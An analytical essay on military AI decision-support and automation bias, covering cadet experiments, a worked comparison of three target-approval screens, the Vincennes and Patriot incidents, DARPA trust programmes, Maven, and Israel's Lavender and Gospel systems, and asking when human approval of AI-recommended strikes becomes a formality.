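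The paper concludes that some of the ethical worry about this software is "not warranted, or is at least premature". The results can't support that conclusion, because they don't rule out effects large enough to worry about. The same team, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, is more careful in a shorter article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, writing that it would be too hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real operations. They also offer a simple explanation for the result, that some cadets may have decided to ignore the labels because the briefing said they could be wrong.

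The experiment's most alarming result involves clips of a stranger in military clothing holding an unusually shaped camera. The paper's statistical model estimates that, when the label was incorrect, cadets correctly held fire 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage, and shot the rest of the time. A correct label raises the first estimate only to 35% and lowers the second to 16%. Even with a clear picture and accurate advice, cadets would still have shot an unarmed person about two times in three. However, the model assumes that labels had the same effect on rifle and camera clips, so it could miss a benefit that was limited to the camera.

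The paper nevertheless describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot. It cites their accuracy with clear footage, which it gives as 96.1% when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have fired. But about half the clips called for each response, so those figures would give an overall score of about 82.5%, and the actual score was 77.6%. The figures make more sense if 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, they shot in about two-thirds of the clips, which is more often than they should have.

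### The case for algorithm aversion

Shereshevsky argues that writers who expect military personnel to rubber-stamp AI recommendations have overlooked extensive research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The gap between human and AI sources was widest for strikes that may kill civilians, which are among the highest-stakes decisions.

The Australian cadets' comments support this. Many said that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a wrong one, although plenty of the later labels were right. The camera clips show the harm that ignoring good advice could do. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a real example. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Cummings blamed a display that left the crew to work out for themselves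 whether the aircraft was climbing. Both accounts may be right, since people under pressure can easily dismiss correct information that is hard to read.

The West Point results fit this case less well. Cadets seldom changed their answers, but they took an algorithm's advice about as often as a person's, so they seem to have been reluctant to take advice from either. The difference from the Israeli results may come from the stakes, because mislabeling a picture of an aircraft does not put lives at risk. It may also come from the task, because the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve someone else's proposal, while the Americans had already committed to an answer.

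Caution toward a machine counts as aversion only if people trust it less than its reliability warrants, and someone who has never seen a system's record has little idea how reliable it is. A commander can question an analyst about a source and hold the analyst responsible afterwards. Wanting stronger evidence from a machine before approving a strike that is likely to kill civilians could be reasonable. The Israeli result shows that people treated the two sources differently, but whether that was a mistake depends on how reliable each source was.

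Outside experiments, operators may not be able to tell human advice from machine advice. The NZ Herald reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used software that combined drone footage with mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians a raid might harm. An officer who trusts a human analyst's proposal may therefore unknowingly be relying on a machine's estimate.

### What the researchers changed on the screen

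None of the main comparisons tested two layouts of the same recommendation. The Israeli study compared sources of intelligence and then added detail. The West Point study compared sources and descriptions of testing. The Australian team changed the picture itself through labels, but a label, right or wrong, is a piece of evidence, while a highlighted row, a preselected answer or a large green button changes only how a recommendation is presented.

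The studies therefore provide little evidence about ranking, defaults, unequal effort or countdowns, and the caution participants showed may not protect operators from any of these. An analyst who distrusts AI can still choose the top row of a list because it is at the top and there are 90 seconds left. People can also be averse to a machine's advice only when they recognise it as advice. A yellow box is obviously the software's work, but a stretch of road the software has left unmarked doesn't look like a recommendation to ignore that stretch.

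Participants in the West Point study also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, a safeguard that many screens lack. Ganapini and colleagues expect this order to weaken the influence of a recommendation. The example screen highlights "Rocket launcher, 87%" before the operator has looked at anything. Cadets who saw the advice first might have followed more of it, including the wrong advice, but the experiment had no such group.

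### Do explanations improve judgment or only persuade?

The Israeli finding about detail matters most to designers, because it suggests that they can change how people respond to AI advice. The abstract calls the added information "explainable AI" features and says they reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluations.

The gap between two approval rates can close because the lower rate rises or because the higher one falls. Suppose that, without the detail, participants approve 70% of strikes based on human intelligence and 60% of those based on AI. If both rates are 70% with the detail, it has made participants more willing to approve the AI's strikes. If both are 60%, it has made them more doubtful about human intelligence, and they approve fewer strikes.

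If the AI's figure rose, one explanation is that the participants' judgment improved. Without details, they had to use the source as a rough guide to the quality of the intelligence. With details, they could assess the intelligence itself, so the source no longer mattered much. The other explanation is that a few specific facts are reassuring, even if they have little to do with the target. The gap would close under either explanation, so its closing is no reason to prefer one over the other.

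Researchers could find out which is right by including strikes that participants should refuse and checking whether detail raised approval of those too. Another test would give some participants details with no bearing on the decision, such as the drone's altitude and the time its flight began. If the gap closed for them too, the content of the explanation would not be the reason.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the researchers varied the detail within one experiment or between the two. A reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post describes only the second experiment as showing the explanatory data. If that is right, the evidence may be that the first experiment found a significant gap and the second didn't, which wouldn't establish that the gaps differed. For example, if each gap has a margin of error of 6 points, a gap of 8 points is significant and a gap of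 4 isn't. But the difference between them is 4 points with a margin of more than 8, so the true gaps could easily be the same size.

The abstract's claim about thoughtful evaluations is some evidence of better judgment, but people can consider a proposal for longer, or give fuller reasons for a decision, and still approve the wrong strike. The American and Australian studies both included wrong advice, which made it possible to distinguish good reliance from bad, but neither tested explanations. An experiment on explanations with the Israeli study's sample size and the Australian study's mix of correct and incorrect labels could probably settle the question.

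### From a short session to a night shift

Half of the West Point cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes. The Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire. Participants were fresh, had one task and made about a dozen decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that their clips were too short to test the effects of fatigue. Some cadets found the pace slow, which gave them time to rely on what they saw themselves. An operator checking a hundredth recommendation at four in the morning has less energy to look closely, and accepting the label takes no effort.

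The advice in these two experiments was also unusually bad. In each, it was wrong about half the time, and no army would keep using software like that. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may therefore be more likely to miss the next mistake than a cadet who has just seen three errors in six clips. The Australian team suggests setting the software's accuracy at 80% in future experiments.

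The Australian cadets could also see when a label was wrong, because the clip showed the object. Many of them distrusted the software because they noticed its mistakes. A targeting cell may not find out for weeks that it mistakenly hit a lorry, if it ever does. Operators who rarely see the system's errors have much less chance to learn to distrust it.

Real stakes could have the opposite effect. The Americans earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for finishing, regardless of how many aircraft they got wrong. Operators who might kill a family by mistake may check far more carefully, and the Israeli result for high collateral damage suggests that they would. But hesitating in combat can also get people killed. If rockets from the valley are landing on the brigade, the operator has a strong reason to accept the label "Rocket launcher" without opening the drone image.

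Participants in the American and Australian studies decided alone, with no commander waiting and no record of how many targets colleagues had approved that day. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A test of individual bias would not detect the resulting mistakes, because they would come from the organisation's decisions. An officer can privately doubt AI and still approve its targets within seconds, as reports from Gaza describe, if the unit expects it.

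Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, and with older officers and non-commissioned officers, who may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties. Researchers could study fatigue in the same experiments by giving each team similar wrong recommendations in the first and tenth hours of a shift and comparing how many it accepts in each.

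## Calibrated trust and mere acceptance

Some of the 2026 results suggest that soldiers are reluctant to follow a machine, and a developer who reads them may decide that the next version of the software should build trust. This could mean calibrating trust, so that operators accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. It could also mean only getting operators to accept more advice, which an interface can do while making their trust less calibrated.

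### Three screens compared

In a hypothetical case, three groups of equally skilled operators judge the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each group uses a different version of the example screen. Screen A has two plain buttons. Screen B has a large green Accept button that is already selected. Screen C has plain buttons but opens the drone image beside each recommendation, so operators don't have to wait for it to load.

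| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70 | 50% |
| Screen B | 76 | 18 | 94% | 78 | 10% |
| Screen C | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 | 80% |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 | 0% |

A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Operators using Screen A accept 60 right recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 70 correct decisions and their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they reject, is 50%.

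A vendor who wants to replace Screen A with Screen B can truthfully report that acceptance rose from 70% to 94% and correct decisions from 70 to 78. But an operator who accepted every recommendation without looking would make 80 correct decisions. Screen B's operators make two fewer because they reject four good recommendations and catch only two bad ones.

Counting correct decisions treats letting a launcher escape and firing on a lorry as equally bad. Anyone who used only that count would conclude that Screen A's operators should stop checking, because Screen A also scores below 80. Suppose instead that firing on the wrong object is *k* times as bad as letting a launcher escape. The total harm is 20 + 10*k* on Screen A, 4 + 18*k* on Screen B, 4 + 4*k* on Screen C and 20*k* for accepting everything.

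If *k* is less than 2, accepting everything does less harm than Screen B. If *k* is more than 2, Screen A does less harm than Screen B. At exactly 2, the harm is 40 for all three. So however a commander weighs the two mistakes, Screen B never does less harm than both of the others. Screen C does less harm than A or B at every value of *k*, and less than accepting everything unless losing a launcher is more than four times as bad as hitting the wrong vehicle.

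Screen B does badly because its operators have almost stopped telling good advice from bad. They accept 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap is 25 points on Screen A and 75 on Screen C.

Catch rates as low as Screen B's are plausible. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots shut it down, a catch rate of 25%. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

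Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two ways operators miss an error. In weak automation bias, they follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Screen C should help with the weak kind, since the image is already open. It may do little for an operator who sees a load of pipes and assumes the computer must know better. That operator might benefit more from seeing how often the software has mistaken lorries for launchers.

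### Why developers may aim for acceptance

Developers can see the acceptance rate immediately but may wait weeks to learn the truth about a strike. Armed forces also want people to use what they have paid for. In *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) cite the military's large investment in such systems as a reason for personnel to build them into their work. They add that people who avoid the tools will lose time working around them. Low usage also threatens vendors' contract renewals.

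Buyers also want speed. Klonowska told the Asser Institute that a state that pays for AI to speed up its operations is unlikely to add procedures that slow them down. Looking at the image on Screen C takes longer than pressing Enter on Screen B, which is almost instant.

The most serious motive is the belief that rejecting good advice leads to deaths. Operators using Screen A let 20 launchers go, compared with four on Screen B. Each of those launchers can fire on the brigade again that evening, and a developer who has met the brigade's wounded may regard a cautious operator as the main danger. This view is not cynical, and for some weapons it may be correct. But the developer also needs to count the eight additional strikes on wrong objects with Screen B.

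### What "trust calibration" projects try to do

Klonowska describes "trust calibration" projects as aiming both to minimise rejection and to make armed forces readier for fast-moving threats. She names none, so it is hard to know how many fit the description.

One project can have both goals, as in the work of Chaparro Osman and colleagues at the American contractor Aptima. They built software that recommends news articles to intelligence analysts, who can accept, reject or ignore each one. A model predicts the response, for instance a 50% chance that the analyst will accept the article, 20% that they will reject it and 30% that they will ignore it. If the response is unexpected, the analyst is prompted to explain it, and the software uses the explanation to adjust later recommendations. The researchers describe these "trust calibrations" as giving the AI "an opportunity to build trust".

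They also warn that too much trust can be catastrophic, and one of their tests checked for excessive trust. Six people used a version of the software that recommended relevant articles and another that recommended mostly irrelevant ones. On average, trust rose with the good version and fell with the bad one, as it should. Six people are too few to establish much, but the design is sound because it includes a system that users should distrust.

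The test of the question box was still under way when the paper appeared. Chaparro Osman and colleagues planned to ask users how far they trusted the software after each set of eight articles. Those ratings would not show whether the articles users accepted were any good. Having the software learn from each analyst's choices is also risky. If an analyst rejects reliable articles because they contradict a favourite theory, the software may stop recommending such articles. The analyst would then accept more recommendations but be worse informed. An analyst who accepts everything would also soon become predictable, so the box would seldom appear for the person who most needs to stop and think.

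### Trust as willingness to delegate

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that measures trust by people's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, uses this definition of trust and contrasts it with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates. The programme has mainly studied battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. When DARPA (2022) announced it, the agency called for "appropriate human trust" and proposed to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers.

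DARPA has since restated its aims in grander terms. On the programme's web page, *In the Moment*, it asks whether aligning "super intelligence" to individual people affects their willingness to delegate when the stakes are high. In *When should machines decide*, it says it wants technology that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The second condition separates calibrated trust from acceptance, so DARPA's stated aim includes both.

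The researchers mostly measure willingness to delegate. They first assess a medic's priorities, such as how strongly the medic favours casualties from the same unit. They then show the medic decisions by algorithms that share those priorities to different degrees. Turek said in Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations* that triage professionals would choose whom to trust with the job without knowing whether a decision came from a person or an algorithm. This prevents a general dislike of machines from affecting their choice.

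In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical personnel. Participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.23), so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either an algorithm matched to them or an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Because they had to delegate, this result does not show that they would rather use either algorithm than decide for themselves.

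Willingness to delegate is a reasonable measure in triage. The programme deliberately uses cases with several right answers, so there are no wrong answers from which to calculate a catch rate. If two competent medics would treat the same casualties in a different order, it makes sense to ask whose priorities an algorithm should follow. Even so, a medic who favours casualties from the same unit will tend to trust an algorithm that does the same, and that trust does not help casualties from other units.

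The measure would suit the example screen poorly, because whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher is a question of fact. An operator might gladly delegate to software that shares the operator's tendency to mistake pipes for launch tubes. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as AI "beyond competence", which implies that someone has to establish competence first. Doing so will matter more as the programme advances, because people who have delegated a decision have no screen on which to catch a mistake. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation" and extends the work to cybersecurity.

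### Engineers beside commanders

A developer can still choose between Screens A, B and C after the software reaches the troops. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Klonowska describes engineers who work alongside commanders and keep changing the interface, the data and the models to suit the military's needs. She calls this "tinkering" and considers it both necessary and problematic, since a small change to the code can have large consequences.

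The engineer may hear about wrong rejections much sooner than wrong acceptances. If an analyst rejects a real launcher and it shells the brigade an hour later, the commander will probably complain that night. If an analyst accepts a lorry as a launcher, the unit may not find out for weeks. An engineer who responds conscientiously to every complaint could therefore move the screen from A towards B, one small change at a time, without anyone deciding that more wrong strikes were acceptable.

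Tinkering can also correct a dangerous design quickly. An engineer who watches an analyst wait 20 seconds for each drone image could start loading the images in advance, which would make Screen A close to Screen C. Someone with access to the software might have fixed some of the faults in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases before anyone died.

### The *Vincennes*

People who want operators to accept more advice can point to the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had worked as designed. He concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone (*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, US Department of Defense,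 1988).

Aegis showed the aircraft on four large screens as a symbol with its course, its speed and a short label that an operator could type. These screens could not display altitude in real time. The altitude appeared as a number on the read-outs at individual consoles. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed throughout the flight and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Yet in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him.

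An operator had also wrongly labeled the aircraft an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew, after a colleague's identification device picked up a military code. The device had to be pointed at a particular distance and did not follow a selected aircraft automatically. The colleague had left it pointed near the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military and civilian aircraft shared, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis itself recorded only a code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can also send it.

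Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and the West Point study makes the same claim. Fogarty's findings do not go that far. The system held the right altitude and code, but a crew member had first entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

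The system made no recommendation, so the crew did not reject a correct one. They overlooked one correct reading and trusted another that they had matched to the wrong aircraft. It is also uncertain how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and was fighting gunboats at the time.

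The officers who reviewed the disaster wanted the right information to be easier to see. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. He also asked for research on stress and for training that included airliners alongside threats. Crowe suggested a simple "ascending" or "descending" indicator and said the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing of operators.

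A large green Accept button would not have prevented the shootdown of Flight 655. The *Vincennes* case is a strong argument for relying on accurate data, and therefore for a display like Screen C.

### The Patriot

Fifteen years later, American Patriot crews in the Iraq war made the opposite mistake. MIT Technology Review explains that the Patriot's screen displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. In March 2003, one crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The object was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew fired and killed both men on board.

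The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

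The operators had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds Cummings gives for a Patriot veto. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a second incident, a Patriot classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the jet's pilot died.

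*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed such problems with classification. Developers did not fully fix them in later upgrades, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The general who commissioned Hawley's work complained of "absolute trust in automation". Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, who had largely done what the Army taught them.

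American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and these two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The crews' catch rate can't be calculated because the published figures don't include how many other friendly aircraft the software misclassified or how many of those labels the crews rejected. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, shows why mistakes were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so few missiles to engage, two mistakes were enough to make nearly one engagement in five wrong, even though the error rate per flight was very low.

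The Patriot also did its main job well. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic system with operators who trust it. If dozens of missiles are approaching, a crew that stops to question each label may let one through. But the Board objected that this way of operating did not suit the war in Iraq, where almost everything in the sky was friendly.

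The Board recommended more operator control, which would require changes to the displays, software and training. Hawley recommended rethinking the operators' role and giving them more expertise. Their training may explain why they lacked it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had faded. A better display alone would not have restored those skills. The British inquiry's published recommendations mostly concerned transponders and airspace coordination.

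Kahn and colleagues treat the two weapons as examples of opposite biases, with the Navy favouring human judgment and the Army favouring the machine. That is a fair description of the training, but the displays had a similar weakness. The captain of the *Vincennes* could see "F-14" on a large screen without the altitude beside it, and the Patriot crew could see the symbol for a missile without any indication of how loosely the software defined one. A person had assigned the first label and a computer the second, but in both cases people acted on the label without information that might have made them doubt it.

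### When raising acceptance is justified

A developer can justify raising acceptance if the additional acceptances do more good than harm. Moving from Screen A to Screen B adds 24 acceptances, of which 16 are right and eight are wrong. Only two-thirds are right, although the software is right 80% of the time overall, because operators using Screen A had some ability to pick out bad recommendations. A vendor who defends the green button by citing the software's average accuracy therefore overstates how often the additional acceptances are right.

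A different button might do better if it led operators to give up only their weakest doubts. They might then accept 16 more right recommendations and just two more wrong ones. That would improve on Screen A unless hitting the wrong object were more than eight times as bad as losing a launcher. Such a trade could make sense for intercepting missiles aimed at a crowded base, but would be much harder to defend for a strike on a vehicle in a valley with a market, where a second look might take only a minute. Screen C requires no such trade, since its operators accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

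If operators add nothing and the software's record is good enough, it may be better to let the software act automatically within limits a commander has openly set than to nudge operators to approve everything. Nudging produces nearly the same strikes but suggests that someone checked them.

To know which case applies, a developer has to find out whether the recommendations that operators rejected were right. This is difficult in the field because a vehicle that is spared drives away, whereas a strike leaves wreckage that someone may examine. The developer can instead run exercises in which the testers know what every object is, or have independent analysts review recorded footage without seeing what the software or the operator decided. The commander should also decide roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other before seeing the results. Otherwise the vendor can choose whichever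 weighting favours the product.

Comparing catch rates between screens requires large tests. A developer would need about 390 wrong recommendations on each screen to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 40%, even if every decision were independent. That means about 1,950 recommendations per screen if the software is wrong one time in five, and about 19,500 if it is wrong one time in 50, so testers may prefer to plant known errors. Measuring the acceptance rate takes fewer recommendations, because every one counts towards it.

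The results hold only for the conditions of the test. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that getting people to intervene exactly when they should is difficult because it depends on the context and the individual. An average catch rate of 50% could mean that every operator catches half the errors, or that half the operators catch all of them and the rest catch none. Developers would need to report results by operator, by workload and by the mix of real targets and harmless objects, and repeat the test whenever the screen or the model changes. They would also need to tell operators what they found. Before 2003, nobody did this effectively with the Patriot's test results.

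## When human approval becomes a formality

On the hypothetical Screen B, a person approved every strike but accepted wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones. Critics of military AI suspect that approval in real targeting cells often works this way, which they call rubber-stamping. Armed forces reply that people make every decision. Both sides could be right, because a person can formally make a decision without checking anything.

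An approval is a formality if the operator would have given it whether or not the recommendation was right. Suppose an analyst accepts the label "Rocket launcher, 87%" and the vehicle really is a launcher. The approval was still a formality if the analyst would have accepted the same label on a lorry carrying pipes, without opening the image to check.

The definition gives an awkward result in single cases. An analyst who studies the image for a minute and is fooled by a good decoy has accepted a wrong recommendation and would surely have accepted a right one too, so the approval counts as a formality even though the analyst checked. The definition is more useful when applied to a pattern of work. If an operator accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, the approvals are formalities. The wider the gap between the two rates, the more of a check the approvals provide.

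Human approval can also catch one kind of mistake but be a formality for another. For example, an analyst might notice when the system labels a bus as a launcher, but never notice when it makes the same mistake with a lorry carrying pipes.

### Speed, delegation and agreement

An operator can approve a recommendation quickly and still have checked it. If the drone image is already open, someone who knows vehicles can spot a load of pipes in two seconds. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and still resisted most of the wrong advice in the easier rounds.

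A commander may also have delegated the decision. Suppose she tests the software on 1,000 known objects in the same valley and season, and it labels 990 correctly. She then orders her analysts to accept its launcher labels on one road for one week. Each approval that week is a formality, but the commander made a real decision when she signed the order, and she can withdraw it. Whether it was a good decision depends on how closely the test conditions matched those of the fighting and how much harm the software's remaining mistakes could do.

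Operators who check every recommendation will still accept nearly all of them if the software is good. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations are right, an excellent operator accepts about 990, and one who never checks accepts all 1,000. The two differ in only about ten cases, but those are the errors the operator is there to catch.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that AI turns human approval into a formality runs as follows:

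1. The way a screen presents recommendations shapes what operators choose.
2. Developers or commands favour presentations that win acceptance.
3. Operators lack the time, information or standing to correct for this.
4. So their approval adds no independent check.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes a version of this argument about Israeli targeting in Gaza, focusing mostly on time pressure.

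The experiments on military personnel count against the first step, since Israeli participants trusted AI less than human analysts and the West Point cadets rarely took advice from either, though none of those experiments compared two layouts. Amoroso and colleagues also expect an effect because people tend to overlook information they aren't shown, a habit Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". But we can't estimate from this general tendency how many wrong strikes a particular screen would add.

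The second step seems to ignore how much a commander loses from a bad strike, which wastes a weapon, may kill civilians or friendly troops, and leaves the real launcher free to fire. A vendor whose software causes a notorious mistake may also lose the contract. Both therefore have reason to want bad recommendations rejected, but this competes with the incentives to raise acceptance described earlier. Those incentives operate every day, while a mistake may never come to light.

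The best evidence for the second step concerns management rather than interface design. An Israeli source quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that targeting staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The step is therefore easier to defend if it covers everything a command does to get operators to accept recommendations, including quotas and praise, though designers are then less to blame.

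Armed forces respond to the third step by pointing out that several people review a target and that many strikes can wait. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time that comes with the task from one that commanders create. Nuclear early warning is their example of the first, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Software that detects a launch sooner gives leaders extra minutes, but they may need all of those minutes, or more, to check that the software is right. The researchers argue that commanders in Gaza created the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the machine. If so, the commanders could also have ended it, and the third step is a claim about how armies choose to work rather than evidence that AI makes proper review impossible.

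Even operators who have time to review a recommendation may lack the standing to reject it. Amoroso and colleagues quote a warning that someone who overrides the software "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas someone who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. They also expect junior staff to copy superiors who approve things easily. A safeguard that relies on a lieutenant being willing to hold up a colonel's strike is weak, regardless of what information the interface shows the lieutenant.

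Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth is too strong. Screen B's operators caught two of the 20 wrong recommendations, so their approval was still a check, though a poor one. Several poor checks can also add up to a good one. If 100 wrong recommendations go to three reviewers in turn, and each catches half of those that reach them, only 12 or 13 get through. But if the second and third reviewers see only the first one's signed summary and approve whatever is in it, 50 get through, each with three signatures. The argument is strongest as a claim about independence, because reviewers who rely on evidence that the software selected, or on each other's signatures, will tend to miss the same mistakes.

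### Maven and "accept, accept, accept"

The closest public account of someone working at a screen like the one in the example comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells her account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

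This is good evidence that a targeter can get into the habit of accepting the software's suggestions. Whether his approvals were formalities depends on why he changed his mind. He had some reason to relax if he had checked the early suggestions and found them right, but not if he had simply tired of questioning them. His case would look much worse if some of the targets he accepted were wrong and he could have known it, but the account doesn't cover that.

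The effect of the targeter's click also matters. GZERO Media describes AI as speeding up the "find and fix" part of targeting, which comes before anyone authorises a strike. Accepting a potential target at that stage may only pass it to someone else, who may study it properly or may assume the targeter already has.

According to Manson, the Maven Smart System now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The daily figures measure the system's capacity, not the number of strikes or human approvals. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview published on 9 April, Manson says US forces had hit more than 12,000 targets in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. That averages roughly 300 a day, although they hit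 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

Manson says that this pace is not necessarily due to AI. But US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said that AI helps cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. Manson thinks the steps leading to a commander's decision now move so fast that people are gradually losing the ability to verify or cross-check.

The military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said of more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 that Maven found potential targets but did not decide on strikes, and that people double-checked its recommendations. These statements identify who decides, but an outsider would also need to know what evidence people looked at and how many wrong recommendations they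 stopped to judge whether the double-checking worked.

### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Israel's systems comes from the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, whose journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reporting. At one point, Lavender's list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people.

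According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, officers reportedly verified a sample of the names on the list for the first two weeks of the war. When the sample showed that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, they stopped these checks and treated the list as an order. An officer then typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. TRT World quotes one officer who said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* repeats +972's claim that officers did not have to examine why the machine had chosen someone, or the raw intelligence behind the choice.

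If these accounts are accurate, the approvals were close to formalities. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man whom it had wrongly marked as a militant. If 100 names on a list were wrong and 15 of them belonged to women, the check would catch at most 15 of the errors.

The sample check might make this a case of delegation, because a command tested the system, learned its error rate and decided to rely on it. But the 10% error rate would apply to the whole list of 37,000 only if the sample was representative, and even then about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked as militants. Lowering the score needed to get onto the list would probably raise the share of mistakes. The army also can't easily use delegation as a defence, because it says it did not delegate the decision.

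The Israel Defense Forces said in June 2024 that a trained human analyst must always identify a target and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) called Lavender a database that helps analysts. He said its entries were only potential targets and analysts had to assess them independently. He added that the decision to attack was a separate process and that every target needed approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents this account alongside the officers'. It also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the software's part "very preliminary" and say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later review its recommendations in a "target room".

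These statements dispute the idea that a 20-second glance was the only check between a person's listing and a bombing. They don't show how long the officer in question spent. The army and its defenders describe what the procedure requires, while the officers describe what they say they did, and a wartime unit can easily have rules it doesn't follow. The 20 seconds may also have been only one stage of a longer review. If so, it matters whether later reviewers re-examined the intelligence or relied on the officer's approval.

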